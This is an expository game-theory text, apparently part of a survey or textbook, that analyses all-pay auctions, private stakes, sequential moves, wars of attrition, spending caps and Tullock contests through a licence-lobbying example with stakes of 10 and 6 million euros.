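No firm spends more than its reach, so C and D never spend more than 6 million. If A spends slightly more than that, only B can outspend it, so A wins one of the two licences. A can therefore guarantee itself a payoff of almost 4 million, and B can guarantee itself almost 2 million in the same way.

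Next, take any three of the four firms and look at the smallest amount that any of them ever spends. A firm that spends this amount has two rivals above it, and they take both licences. Its chance of winning is therefore zero or arbitrarily close to zero, so its average payoff cannot be positive. (Siegel handles ties separately, showing that no firm would accept a tie it could break by spending a cent more.) Every group of three contains such a firm, so at least two of the four earn nothing on average, and those two must be C and D.

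It remains to show that A and B earn no more than 4 and 2 million. If A never spent more than 5 million, C could spend slightly more than that, beat A and D for certain, and take a licence at a profit of nearly 1 million, which contradicts C's payoff of zero. The same contradiction arises for any cap below 6 million, so A must sometimes spend about 6 million or more. Even if A always won when it spent that much, it would earn at most 4 million. A earns the same from every amount it uses, so its payoff is 4 million. The same reasoning gives B's payoff.

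The argument does not depend on how much a losing firm pays, as long as it pays something. If the government refunds half of the loser's spending in the contest between the stakes of 10 and 6, the payoffs stay at 4 and 0, but A wins about 73 per cent of the time instead of 70, and total payments rise from 4.8 to about 4.9 million. As the refund approaches 100 per cent, A wins almost always and total payments approach 6 million, which is what an ordinary auction would raise.

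Levine, Mattozzi and Modica (2024) show in *The tripartite auction folk theorem* that, for two bidders with known stakes, the all-pay auction usually gives the bidders the same payoffs as a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its own bid or one in which the winner pays the loser's bid. They conclude that a group should not care whether it fights an election, where both sides pay for their campaigns, or bribes legislators who accept only the winning offer. The result can fail when binding caps constrain two equally willing bidders, or when fixed entry costs keep one side out. It also applies only to the bidders' payoffs. With stakes of 10 million and 6 million, the all-pay auction raises 1.2 million less than the auctions in which only the winner pays, and it sometimes gives the prize to the firm that values it less.

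Siegel's result also applies when different rivals have the advantage at different scores. Suppose three firms compete for one licence worth 10 million to each of them, and the firm with the most influence gets it. To reach an influence score of 100, the first firm would have to spend 7 million, the second 10 million and the third 15 million. But the third has contacts in the ministry, so its first few points cost it almost nothing. The threshold is 100 and the expected payoffs are 3 million, 0 and 0, so the three firms together spend 7 million on average.

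In this example the third firm takes part even though it earns nothing on average. If it stayed out, the other two would leave small scores so likely to win that the third firm could profit from one, which would contradict its payoff of zero. So it invests and sometimes wins, and its presence changes what the others spend without changing the total. If the third firm's friends were so good that it could get a score for free that would cost the first firm 10 million, there would be an equilibrium in pure strategies in which the third firm wins and nobody spends anything.

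The borderline cases are of two kinds. In the first, another player besides player m + 1 has a power of exactly zero, as with stakes of 10, 6 and 6. Baye and colleagues' calculations show that the payoffs still follow the formula there, but with less regular costs they need not. In the second, player m + 1's cost is flat just before the threshold. Suppose a licence is worth 10 million to each of two firms. The second firm's cost rises to 10 million at a score of 20 and stays there until 100, while the first firm pays 0.09 million per point. In one equilibrium the first firm earns 10 − 9 = 1 million, which matches the formula. In another, neither firm scores above 20 and the first earns 8.2 million. This other equilibrium disappears if the second firm's cost rises a little between 20 and 100.

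The formula does not give how often each player wins or how much each spends. Siegel (2008), in *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*, gives a procedure that constructs the strategies from the payoffs for m prizes and m + 1 players. With uneven costs, a player's strategy can skip a range of scores. In one of his examples, with three players and two prizes, one player uses low scores and high scores but none in between.

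Under other changes to the model, reach alone is not enough. Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions*, study two prizes of different value and find that, in general, it is no longer clear which player will earn the most. Shelegia and Wilson (2022), in *Costly Participation and Default Allocations in All-Pay Contests*, add a cost of entering and a rule for awarding the prize if nobody enters, as when a contract stays with the incumbent unless a rival bids. They need a second number, which they call strength, to measure how keen a player is to enter when its rival does not. If both players have low strength, neither competes. The entry cost and default rule can also restore a unique equilibrium to contests among three or more identical players.

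### When a rival's spending changes the prize

All these models assume that the loser's spending doesn't change the value of the prize, but in many conflicts it does. A longer fight for a city destroys more of it, and a lobbyist's donation to a candidate makes it more likely that the candidate will be in office to reward whichever lobbyist wins. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2012), in *Contests with rank-order spillovers*, solved the case of two identical players whose spending affects each other's payoffs linearly. Betto and Thomas (2024), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, let the players differ and the effects take almost any form, and proved that a contest between two players still has exactly one equilibrium.

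The shortcut through payoffs fails here, because a player cannot tell what certain victory is worth without knowing how much its rival is likely to have spent. Betto and Thomas therefore derive the probabilities first and then the payoffs. The contest with stakes of 10 and 6 is the simplest example. For B to be indifferent between spending levels, A's spending must have a density of 1/6 per million, which adds up to a probability of one at 6 million. For A to be indifferent, B's spending must have a density of 1/10, which would add up to one only at 10 million. Both players must have the same maximum spending, so it is the lower of the two, 6 million. B's density adds up to only 0.6 by then, so B spends nothing with probability 0.4. With spillovers the densities are harder to compute, since each depends on how the rival spreads its spending at lower levels, but the remaining steps are the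 same.

Their most surprising result is that a player with higher costs and a lower value for the prize can end up with the higher payoff. A small example shows how this can happen with higher costs alone. Two armies fight over a city worth 10 to either of them when intact, and each unit that the loser sent destroys 1 of that value. Army 2 has a cost of 1 per unit. Army 1 has a cost of 2 for each of its first two units and 0.6 for each one after that, so its total cost is higher at every size that either side uses in equilibrium, up to about 6.3 units. Yet army 1 earns about 0.9 on average, while army 2 sends no units about 9 per cent of the time and earns nothing on average.

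Adding a unit to an already large army helps only against a rival of about the same size, and beating such a rival wins a ruined city. Costs at the top of the range therefore matter more than costs at the bottom, and army 1 has the lower cost per unit at the top. As a result, subsidising the weaker side can make it worse off. Some players would gain by committing in advance to higher costs, for instance by choosing an inefficient technology.

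## Private stakes, observed moves and spending caps

In the contest with stakes of 10 and 6 million euros, both firms know both stakes, choose their spending at the same time and can spend without a limit. Changing any one of these assumptions can remove the randomness from the equilibrium, though some changes bring it back in another form.

### When only the firm knows its stake

Suppose two firms have independent stakes, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10 million, and each firm knows only its own. If we count money in units of 10 million, stakes lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that both firms follow the same rule, spending b(v) when their stake is v, and that b(v) rises with v.

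A firm with stake v could deviate by spending b(w), the amount the rule prescribes for some other stake w. It would then outspend its rival whenever the rival's stake is below w, which happens with probability w, so its average payoff would be v·w − b(w). In equilibrium this payoff must be largest at w = v. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero at that point gives b′(v) = v. A firm with a stake of zero spends nothing, so b(v) = v²/2. The payoff from imitating stake w is then v²/2 − (v − w)²/2, which is largest at w = v.

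A firm with a stake of 6 million spends 1.8 million, and one with a stake of 9 million spends 4.05 million. Neither firm randomises, and the licence always goes to the firm that values it more. From its rival's point of view, however, each firm's spending is random, and is at most x with probability √(2x).

Each firm spends 1.67 million on average. The winner values the licence at 6.67 million on average, so the firms together keep half of its value. If both firms had known that each valued the licence at 10 million, they would have kept nothing on average.

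The same argument works for other distributions and for more firms. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a paper on auctions among cryptocurrency traders, gives the general formula. With two firms, b(v) is the chance that the rival's stake is below v, multiplied by the average stake below v. With n firms and evenly spread stakes, b(v) = (n − 1)/n · vⁿ. Adding a third firm cuts spending from 1.8 to 1.44 million for a firm with a stake of 6 million, but raises it from 4.05 to 4.86 million for a firm with a stake of 9 million. Total spending rises on average from 3.33 to 5 million. If everyone knew the stakes, a third firm with a lower stake than the other two would stay out.

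If the ministry published both stakes before the firms spent anything, total spending would fall, according to a proof by Florian Morath and Johannes Münster that Rentschler and Turocy (2015) cite in *Two-bidder all-pay auctions with interdependent valuations, including the highly competitive case*. With two evenly spread stakes, it falls from 3.33 to 2.78 million. The firms earn 3.33 million between them either way. The other 0.56 million is lost because firms that know each other's stakes randomise their spending, so the licence sometimes goes to the firm that values it less.

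### From fixed rules back to random draws

The licence contest with stakes between 10 and 10.1 million illustrated Harsanyi's idea, now called purification, that a mixed equilibrium can be the limit of equilibria in which every player follows a fixed rule. Amann and Leininger (1996) prove this for the all-pay auction in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*. In their example, the probability that a stake is below v is vᵏ, so the stakes cluster more tightly near 1 (10 million) as k grows.

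In equilibrium, a firm with stake v spends b(v) = k/(k + 1) · vᵏ⁺¹, where amounts are in units of 10 million and a stake is at most v with probability vᵏ. From the rival's point of view, the firm spends at most x with probability ((k + 1)x/k) raised to the power k/(k + 1). As k grows, this probability approaches x, so spending becomes uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 million, as it is when the firms know the stakes. With k = 99, a firm with a stake of 9.9 million spends 3.6 million and one with a stake of 9.99 million spends 9 million. On average, total spending is k/(k + 1) of the licence's average value to the winner: half for k = 1, nine tenths for k = 9 and 99 per cent for k = 99. Amann and Leininger conclude that the textbook result, in which equal rivals use up the whole prize, is a limiting case of contests in which they use up only part of it.

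### One firm probably stronger than the other

If the firms draw their stakes from different distributions, they follow different spending rules. Amann and Leininger prove that there is exactly one equilibrium for two firms with independent stakes spread continuously over the same range. Suppose A's stake is below v with probability v⁵ and B's with probability v², where v is in units of 10 million, so the average stakes are 8.3 and 6.7 million. B then spends nothing if its stake is below 3.75 million, which has probability 9/64. At most higher stakes, B spends more than A would with the same stake. A with a stake of 8 million spends as much as B with 6.3 million, so B can win the licence even when A values it more.

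Amann and Leininger describe the equilibrium through a differential equation. Ding (2026), in *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions*, gives a direct formula that covers every pair of independent distributions in which a stake of exactly zero has no probability of its own. The trick is to describe a firm by its rank p, the share of its possible stakes that lie below its actual one. Let Q₁(p) be the stake of firm 1 at rank p, let b₁(p) be its spending, and let φ(p) be the rank at which firm 2 spends the same amount. The derivation takes three steps:

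- Firm 1 can beat slightly more of firm 2's ranks by spending slightly more, and in equilibrium the extra spending per extra rank equals firm 1's stake. So b₂′(φ(p)) = Q₁(p), and in the same way b₁′(p) = Q₂(φ(p)).
- Since b₁(p) = b₂(φ(p)), it follows that φ′(p)/Q₂(φ(p)) = 1/Q₁(p).
- The highest ranks of both firms spend the same, so adding up from the top, the sum of 1/stake over the ranks above p must equal the same sum for firm 2 above φ(p).

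The firm with the larger sum over all its ranks has some low ranks left over, and it spends nothing at those ranks. Each firm's spending starts at zero at its lowest competing rank and rises with rank, at a rate equal to the rival's stake at the rank where the rival spends the same amount.

Suppose everyone knows that A's stake is 20 million, while B's is private and evenly spread between 0 and 10 million. In units of 10 million, the sum of 1/stake is 1/2 for A and −ln p for B above rank p, and the two are equal at p = 0.607. B therefore stays out if its stake is below 6.07 million and otherwise spends 2 million for every million above that. Because A's stake is fixed, A has to randomise, over amounts up to 7.87 million. If B's stake is 10 million, it earns 2.13 million. It would earn nothing if everyone knew its stake, because A would spend more on average against a rival it knew to be that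 strong.

Ding also proves that the licence is certain to go to the firm with the higher stake only if both firms draw from the same distribution.

Private stakes can reverse the rule that an uneven contest brings in less money. With known stakes, raising A's from 10 to 20 million while B's stays at 10 cuts total spending from 10 to 7.5 million. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, shows that when stakes are private and can be as low as zero, making one of two equal firms slightly stronger raises the total. If both firms' stakes are spread between 0 and 10 million, for example, extending A's range to 20 million raises total spending from 3.33 to 4.33 million. B then spends less than before if its own stake is below 7.5 million. With a higher stake it spends more, since it can no longer count on an easy win.

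Kirkegaard's result holds even when the stakes are almost certain, as long as stakes near zero remain possible, though the increase in strength may then have to be tiny to raise spending. Ding shows that if no stake can be close to zero, slightly strengthening one of two equal firms may raise or lower total spending. Weakening one of them always lowers it.

### When private stakes do not remove the mixing

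A fixed rule, which sets one spending amount for each stake, is enough only if no single stake has a positive probability, except for stakes so low that the firm stays out. Suppose each firm's private stake is either 6 or 10 million with equal probability. A firm with a stake of 6 million cannot always spend the same amount, because half the time its rival has the same stake and would spend slightly more to win. In equilibrium, a firm with a stake of 6 million picks its spending at random, with every amount from 0 to 3 million equally likely, and a firm with a stake of 10 million does the same from 3 to 8 million.

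This division can break down if the stakes are related. Rentschler and Turocy give the example of firms that rely on similar market research when deciding how much to invest in a new product. A favourable forecast then suggests both that the prize is valuable and that competition will be strong. In the example with stakes of 6 and 10 million, the equilibrium keeps its separate ranges only if the probability that the firms' stakes are the same is between 0.375 and 0.625.

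At σ = 0.8, a firm with a stake of 10 million expects its rival to have the same stake, so it sometimes does better to spend little. In the symmetric equilibrium it spends between 0 and 10 million, and about 41 per cent of the time it spends less than 5.3 million, the most that a firm with the lower stake spends. When the stakes differ, the firm with the lower one wins about one time in five. A firm with the higher stake earns nothing on average, compared with 2 million when the stakes are independent. With more than two possible stakes, a firm's spending may fall in two separate ranges, and there may be several equilibria with different payoffs.

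### When one firm sees the other's move

Suppose both firms again know the stakes of 10 and 6 million, but one spends first and the other sees how much. In *The Generalized Stackelberg Equilibrium of the All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, Konrad and Leininger (2005) solve such contests by working backwards from the last move.

If A moves first, B will outspend any amount below 6 million and give up at 6 million. A therefore does best to spend 6 million, for a sure gain of 4 million. If B moves first, A will outspend anything below 10 million. B cannot gain by spending that much, so it spends nothing and A gets the licence for free.

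| Order of moves | Total spending (millions) | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 4.8 on average | 4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A first | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B first | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Neither firm needs to randomize in either order, because the second to move already knows what the first spent. The solution still needs a rule for ties. Konrad and Leininger let the later firm win a tie if it can still profit at that price and lose it otherwise. Without such a rule, A would have to spend just over 6 million, and there is no smallest amount above 6 million.

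If the firms can choose when to move, A wants to move late. B earns nothing whatever it does, so it is indifferent about when to move. Konrad and Leininger emphasize the equilibrium in which B moves first and nobody spends anything, but this requires B to choose to move early despite its indifference. Extra rivals can also reduce A's advantage. If a third firm with a stake of 5 million moves late alongside A, A earns only 5 million.

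Firms have a stronger incentive to move late when their stakes are private. Deng, Fu and colleagues find that a later mover always expects a higher payoff, and that if firms can choose their timing, they all wait until the last period, which makes the contest simultaneous again.

Firms still randomise after seeing each other's spending halfway through a contest if both can spend more afterwards. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) model two firms with equal stakes that spend in two rounds. Suppose the licence is worth 10 million to each firm, and both can see that A spent 3 million in the first round and B nothing. In the second round, each firm adds nothing with probability 0.3 and otherwise raises its total to a random amount between 3 and 10 million. A wins 54.5 per cent of the time and spends 5.45 million on average, so its head start is worth exactly the 3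 million it spent in the first round. Goel and colleagues prove that expected payoffs are zero and total spending averages 10 million under a wide range of disclosure rules, provided that the firms do not randomise in the first round.

If an attacker can observe a defender's arrangement before striking, the defender is in a similar position to the firm that moves first, but on several fronts at once.

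### The war of attrition

In a war of attrition, rivals keep spending until one of them quits. Biologists introduced the model to describe animals that display at each other over food or territory, and economists use it for firms that make losses while each waits for the other to leave the market. The winner stops spending when the loser quits, so both spend the same amount, whereas in an all-pay auction the winner pays its own, larger bid.

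Suppose firms A and B, with stakes of 10 and 6 million, spend at the same pace and can quit at any moment. A is indifferent between quitting now and holding on a little longer only if the extra spending equals its stake multiplied by the chance that B quits in that time. B must therefore quit at a rate of 1/10 per million spent by each firm, and by the same reasoning A must quit at a rate of 1/6. These rates stay constant because money already spent can't be recovered, so each firm always faces the same choice. The probability that A has quit by the time each firm has spent x million is 1 − e^(−x/6), and for B it is 1 − e^(−x/10).

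Firm A, which has the higher stake, quits at a faster rate than firm B, so B wins five times out of eight. A has more to gain from holding on, so it is indifferent between holding on and quitting only if B is unlikely to quit soon.

| | All-pay auction | War of attrition with constant rates |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0.7 | 0.375 |
| A's average payoff (millions) | 4 | 0 |
| B's average payoff (millions) | 0 | 0 |
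| Average total spending (millions) | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Most that a firm might spend (millions) | 6 | no limit |

Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, shows that the war of attrition raises more than the all-pay auction whenever two firms have unequal stakes and constant costs. In the all-pay auction, A can always guarantee itself a profit of nearly 4 million by spending just over 6 million in a single bid. A cannot do this in the constant-rate equilibrium of the war of attrition, because B keeps spending as long as the next million seems worth risking. In that equilibrium, both firms spend more than 10 million about 7 per cent of the time, even though the licence is worth less than that total to either of them.

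The war of attrition also has equilibria in which it ends immediately. If B plans never to quit, A's best reply is to quit at once. If A would quit whenever it was still in the contest, B loses nothing by planning never to quit. The same holds with the roles reversed. Following Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), Vartiainen excludes these equilibria, arguing that the loser's plan would no longer make sense if the fight went on. That objection works if the winner plans to stop at some limit, since the loser should then hold on when the limit is near, but not if the winner plans never to stop.

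There are also equilibria in between, in which one firm quits at the outset with some probability and, if it doesn't, both firms then quit at the constant rates. If B quits at the outset half the time, A earns 5 million on average and total spending averages 3.75 million. Average total spending can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 7.5 million, depending on the equilibrium.

With private stakes there are also infinitely many equilibria. Amann and Leininger choose among them by having the winner pay a weighted average of the two amounts, with weight λ on the loser's and 1 − λ on its own. For any λ below 1 there is only one equilibrium. A small weight on the winner's own spending is realistic, since a firm needs a moment to notice that its rival has quit. If both stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then as λ approaches 1 the equilibrium approaches one in which a firm with stake v holds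 on until it has spent −v − ln(1 − v). If stakes instead range up to 10 million, a firm with a stake of 9 million will spend up to 14 million, although the two firms' average total is 3.33 million, as in the all-pay auction. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) derives the symmetric equilibrium by instead assuming a tiny chance that either side is of a type that never concedes.

When the stakes are known and unequal, the same change in the price leads to a very different result from the constant-rate equilibrium. For stakes of 10 and 6 million, B stays out from the start with probability (1 − (1 − λ)^0.4)/λ. This is 0.4 in the all-pay auction, where λ = 0, and rises to 0.67 at λ = 0.9 and 0.85 at λ = 0.99. In the limit as λ approaches 1, B always gives up at once. The constant-rate equilibrium, in which the weaker firm usually wins, therefore looks like a poor prediction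 when everyone knows which side has more to gain.

### Spending caps

Suppose the government caps each firm's spending at 2.5 million in the contest with stakes of 10 million for A and 6 million for B. It settles ties by a coin toss. A firm that spends the cap at least ties, so its expected profit is at least 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 million if it is A and 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 million if it is B. If its rival spends the cap, a firm that spends less is sure to lose. Both firms therefore spend 2.5 million, for a total of 5 million, compared with an average of 4.8 million without the cap.

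*Caps on Political Lobbying* proves that when the cap is below half the lower stake, the only equilibrium is for both players to spend the full cap. *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for two players limited by equal budgets instead of a cap.

| Cap (millions) | Total spending | A's chance of winning | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
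| None | 4.8 | 0.7 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Caps between 2.4 and 3 million raise total spending. Without a cap, B stays out 40 per cent of the time because A can always outspend it. With such a cap, A can no longer do this, so B always competes. Both firms are better off with a cap only if it is below 1 million.

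A cap between 3 and 6 million changes the firms' strategies but not their average spending. With a cap of 4 million, A spends exactly 4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise draws an amount between 0 and 2 million. B spends nothing with probability 0.4, the cap with probability 0.4, and an amount between 0 and 2 million otherwise. Neither ever spends between 2 and 4 million, because the chance of winning jumps when a firm goes up to the cap. As the cap falls towards 3 million, the lower range shrinks to nothing. Just below 3 million, B's probability of staying out drops from 0.4 to zero, and total average spending jumps from 4.8 to nearly 6 million.

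If the stakes reflect what the licence is worth to society, the cap wastes value, because B wins the licence half the time instead of 30 per cent. Che and Gale point out that the cap may instead add value if B is a large, loosely organised group such as consumers, because its members rely on one another to lobby and so the group seems to value the licence less than it does.

Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein, in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, argued that the result does not hold if firms can break the cap and pay a fine. If both firms face the same costs, each in effect chooses its total outlay, including the fine. The larger outlay still wins, so the firms choose the same outlays as before, but part of the money now goes to fines instead of to the politician. Che and Gale, in a reply also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, accept this but show that a soft cap can still raise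 the firms' total costs if those costs differ. For example, the stronger lobbyist may be the better fund-raiser and rely more on money. A cap then pushes it into less efficient kinds of lobbying and narrows its lead.

With private stakes and equal firms, even a strict cap lowers spending. Suppose the stakes are evenly spread between 0 and 10 million and the cap is 2.5 million. Firms with stakes above 5 million spend the cap, and the others spend what they would have without it. Those with stakes between 5 and 7.1 million spend more than they would have without the cap, and those above 7.1 million spend less. Total spending falls on average from 3.33 to 2.92 million. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) reports a general proof of this result for equal firms with private stakes. It also shows that caps lower spending in contests with very many players, as long as marginal costs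 do not rise with spending. In both cases all players face much the same competition, so there is no discouraged underdog who would return to the contest because of a cap.

*The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matĕjka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere, 2002) finds that a lower cap can raise spending for particular stakes, but always lowers expected spending if the government sets it before it knows the stakes. Most lobbying laws set one cap for many future contests, so Che and Gale's perverse effect is a better argument against capping a particular contest with a clear favourite than against caps in general.

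## Contests in which the larger investment wins only more often

The smaller spender sometimes wins, perhaps because a minister prefers its plans or a scandal hurts its rival. The Tullock contest allows for this, unlike the larger-wins rule. If firm A spends x and firm B spends y, A wins with probability x^R/(x^R + y^R), where the exponent R is the contest's decisiveness. If neither spends anything, each wins with probability 1/2.

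If A spends 4 million euros and B spends 3 million, A's chance of winning is 50 per cent at R = 0, 57 per cent at R = 1 (the lottery rule), 64 per cent at R = 2, 81 per cent at R = 5 and 99.7 per cent at R = 20. As R grows without limit, the contest approaches the all-pay auction.

The formula has a simple justification, which Amegashie (2012), in *A nested contest*, takes from Luis Corchón and Matthias Dahm. Suppose the minister leans towards one firm, but the firms don't know which. The minister values A's campaign at (1 − θ)·x^R and B's at θ·y^R, where θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A then wins whenever θ is below x^R/(x^R + y^R), and the probability of that is the same fraction, as in Tullock's formula.

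### Equal stakes and the limit at R = 2

Suppose both firms value the licence at 10 million euros, and A spends x million and B spends y million. If A wins with probability p, then p rises at the rate R·p(1 − p)/x as A spends more. A stops adding money when 10·R·p(1 − p) = x, and B stops when 10·R·p(1 − p) = y. The left-hand sides are the same, so the firms spend equal amounts and p is 1/2. Each firm then spends 10·R/4 million, or R/4 of the prize, which is 2.5 million at R = 1 and 5 million at R = 2.

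Each firm then earns 5 − 2.5R million on average, which is negative if R is above 2. At R = 3, for example, the condition requires each firm to spend 7.5 million for an even chance of winning 10 million, so either would do better to stay out. But if B stayed out, A would cut its spending to almost nothing, and B would come back in. No other pair of fixed amounts meets both conditions, so there is no pure equilibrium above R = 2.

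When R is at most 2, each firm's amount is its best reply to the other's. If R is at most 1, each extra euro raises a firm's chance of winning by less than the one before, so the firm does best to stop when another euro would add less than a euro to its expected winnings. If R is between 1 and 2, the first few euros achieve very little and the payoff falls before it rises, so a firm must also compare its amount with spending nothing. The amount is at least as good as spending nothing as long as R is no more than 2.

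The equilibrium is also unique. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) proves that if a contest has a pure equilibrium in which any deviation strictly hurts the deviator, it has no other equilibrium, pure or mixed. For two firms with equal stakes, this can be shown by adding the rival's spending to each firm's payoff. Neither firm can influence the added term, so its incentives stay the same, but the two payoffs now always add up to 10 million. In a two-player constant-sum game, combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another gives an equilibrium too. A second equilibrium would therefore give at least one firm another best reply to the rival's original amount, which is impossible because any deviation from the original equilibrium strictly hurts the deviator.

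By the same calculation, each of n equal firms spends R(n − 1)/n² of the prize's value. The firms break even or better only if R ≤ n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three firms and 1.11 for ten. At that limit, their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

Above the limit, some of the firms can stay out. Suppose three firms each have 10 million at stake and R = 1.6. If all three took part, each would spend 3.56 million for a one-in-three chance and lose money on average. If two of them spend 4 million each and the third spends nothing, no firm can gain by changing its spending. Equilibria in which one firm stays out start at R ≈ 1.35, so between 1.35 and 1.5 they exist alongside the one in which all three take part. The strict-equilibrium argument doesn't carry over, because it needs a constant-sum game between two players. Ewerhart (2025) derives thresholds of R for equilibria in which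 only some players are active, in *On asymmetric equilibria in rent-seeking contests with strictly increasing returns*.

Ewerhart (2026) proves in *Solving the n-player Tullock contest* that spending, chances of winning and payoffs cannot in general be written with basic arithmetic and roots. The exceptions are contests with two players, equal stakes or R = 1. Otherwise one has to solve the contest numerically.

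### Stakes of 10 and 6 million

If A's stake is 10 million and B's is 6 million, A spends x = 10·R·p(1 − p) and B spends y = 6·R·p(1 − p). The firms therefore spend in proportion to their stakes, and A wins with probability p = 10^R/(10^R + 6^R). Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes*, find the same proportionality for rivals who value the prize equally but have different costs.

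B's average payoff is 6(1 − p)(1 − Rp) million, so B takes part only if Rp is at most 1. For stakes v1 ≥ v2, this means R ≤ 1 + (v2/v1)^R. The upper limit on R is 2 for equal stakes and 1.47 for stakes of 10 million and 6 million. Luck must therefore play a larger role in an uneven contest for a pure equilibrium to exist, because the underdog drops out at a lower R.

When R is between 1.47 and 2, only B randomises. B must be indifferent between taking part and staying out, so whenever it takes part, Rp = 1, where p is A's chance of winning. At R = 1.7, A always spends 3.05 million, while B stays out 26 per cent of the time and otherwise spends 2.47 million. Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, proves that a contest between two players with unequal stakes has only one equilibrium for any R up to 2.

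| R | A's average spending (millions) | B's average spending | Total | A's chance of winning | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.74 | 1.97 | 0.56 | 4.41 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 3.75 | 0.63 | 3.91 | 0.84 |
| 1.47 | 3.20 | 1.92 | 5.12 | 0.68 | 3.59 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 3.05 | 1.83 | 4.88 | 0.70 | 3.91 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 0.70 | 4 | 0 |
| All-pay auction | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 0.70 | 4 | 0 |

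Total spending is highest at R = 1.47, which gives the most decisive contest in which B always takes part. A politician who wants money from these two lobbyists would therefore like to keep some luck in the decision. But if the politician can handicap A by discounting A's spending just enough to make the contest even, total spending is 4R million, so it rises from 4 million at R = 1 to 8 million at R = 2. Ewerhart proves that a politician who can set the handicap always prefers the more decisive contest.

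### Infinitely many amounts

With equal stakes and R above 2, both firms have to randomise. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries proved in 1994 that a symmetric mixed equilibrium exists in which the firms together spend, on average, the whole value of the prize. They approximated it by solving the contest on grids of possible amounts, but this left open which amounts the firms use. Ewerhart (2014) showed in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* that each firm uses infinitely many separate amounts, which get ever closer to zero, and plays each with positive probability. In the all-pay auction, by contrast, firms spread their spending smoothly.

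The proof uses analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. If such a function takes the same value at infinitely many points that crowd around a point of its domain, it must be constant. Against a rival who spends y, a firm's payoff 10·x^R/(x^R + y^R) − x is analytic at every positive x. Ewerhart extends the payoff to complex numbers to show that it stays analytic after averaging over the rival's possible spending. In equilibrium, every amount that a firm uses gives it the same expected payoff. If these amounts filled an interval, or crowded around some positive amount, every positive amount would have to give that payoff. This is impossible because a firm that spends 20 million loses at least 10 million and one that spends 30 million loses at least 20 million. The positive amounts are therefore isolated and can crowd only around zero. The argument fails for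 the all-pay auction because payoffs there jump at ties.

It remains to show that the list never ends. Neither firm can spend exactly zero with positive probability, because the other would then gain by spending a cent. Suppose there were a smallest positive amount z. A firm that spends z never spends more than its rival, so its chance of losing is at least 1/2. For z to be a best reply, it must equal 10·R·p(1 − p) averaged over the rival's amounts, which makes z at least R/2 times the firm's average winnings. If R is above 2, the firm loses money at z and would do better to stay out. So there is always a smaller amount. Amounts near zero cost almost nothing and almost never win, so the average payoff is zero and the firms' combined spending equals the prize on average.

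Ewerhart calculated the amounts numerically, keeping only the largest 14. For stakes of 10 million, the three largest are:

| R | Largest amount (millions) | Second largest | Third largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.56 (89% of the time) | 0.72 (9%) | 0.14 (2%) |
| 3 | 6.01 (79%) | 1.44 (14%) | 0.47 (4%) |
| 5 | 7.19 (55%) | 3.62 (20%) | 2.15 (10%) |
| 10 | 8.39 (31%) | 6.18 (16%) | 4.80 (12%) |

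A rough calculation, which Ewerhart uses as the starting point for the exact one, comes close to these numbers. It assumes that a firm using a larger amount on the list always beats a firm using a smaller one, so luck matters only when both use the same amount. If the firms use the largest amount with probability q, the stopping condition makes that amount R·q/4 of the prize. A firm that spends it wins with probability 1 − q/2, which must equal the share of the prize it spends, so q = 4/(R + 2). At R = 3 the firm spends 6 million 80 per cent of the time, compared with the exact values of 6.01 million and 79 per cent. Each further probability on the list is the previous one multiplied by (R − 2)/(R + 2).

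Amounts between those on the list lose money. At R = 3, a firm that spends 3.5 million loses about 0.2 million on average, because that is too little to threaten a rival who spends 6 million and more than it takes to beat one who spends 1.4 million. Ewerhart calls this the cost of being halfhearted. Firms that keep to the listed amounts often spend more in total than the licence is worth. At R = 3, both choose the largest amount 63 per cent of the time, and together spend 12 million on a licence worth 10 million. In the all-pay auction, their total spending exceeds the licence's value only half the time.

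### How far the all-pay auction can stand in for a noisy contest

When the stakes are unequal and R is above 2, the equilibrium is a rescaled version of the one for equal stakes. Suppose A's stake is 10 million, B's is 6 million and R = 3. A draws from the list of amounts for equal stakes of 6 million, so it spends 3.61 million 79 per cent of the time. B stays out with probability 0.4 and otherwise draws from the same list. The firms' average spending, chances of winning and payoffs are the same as in the all-pay auction, even though neither firm spreads its spending evenly.

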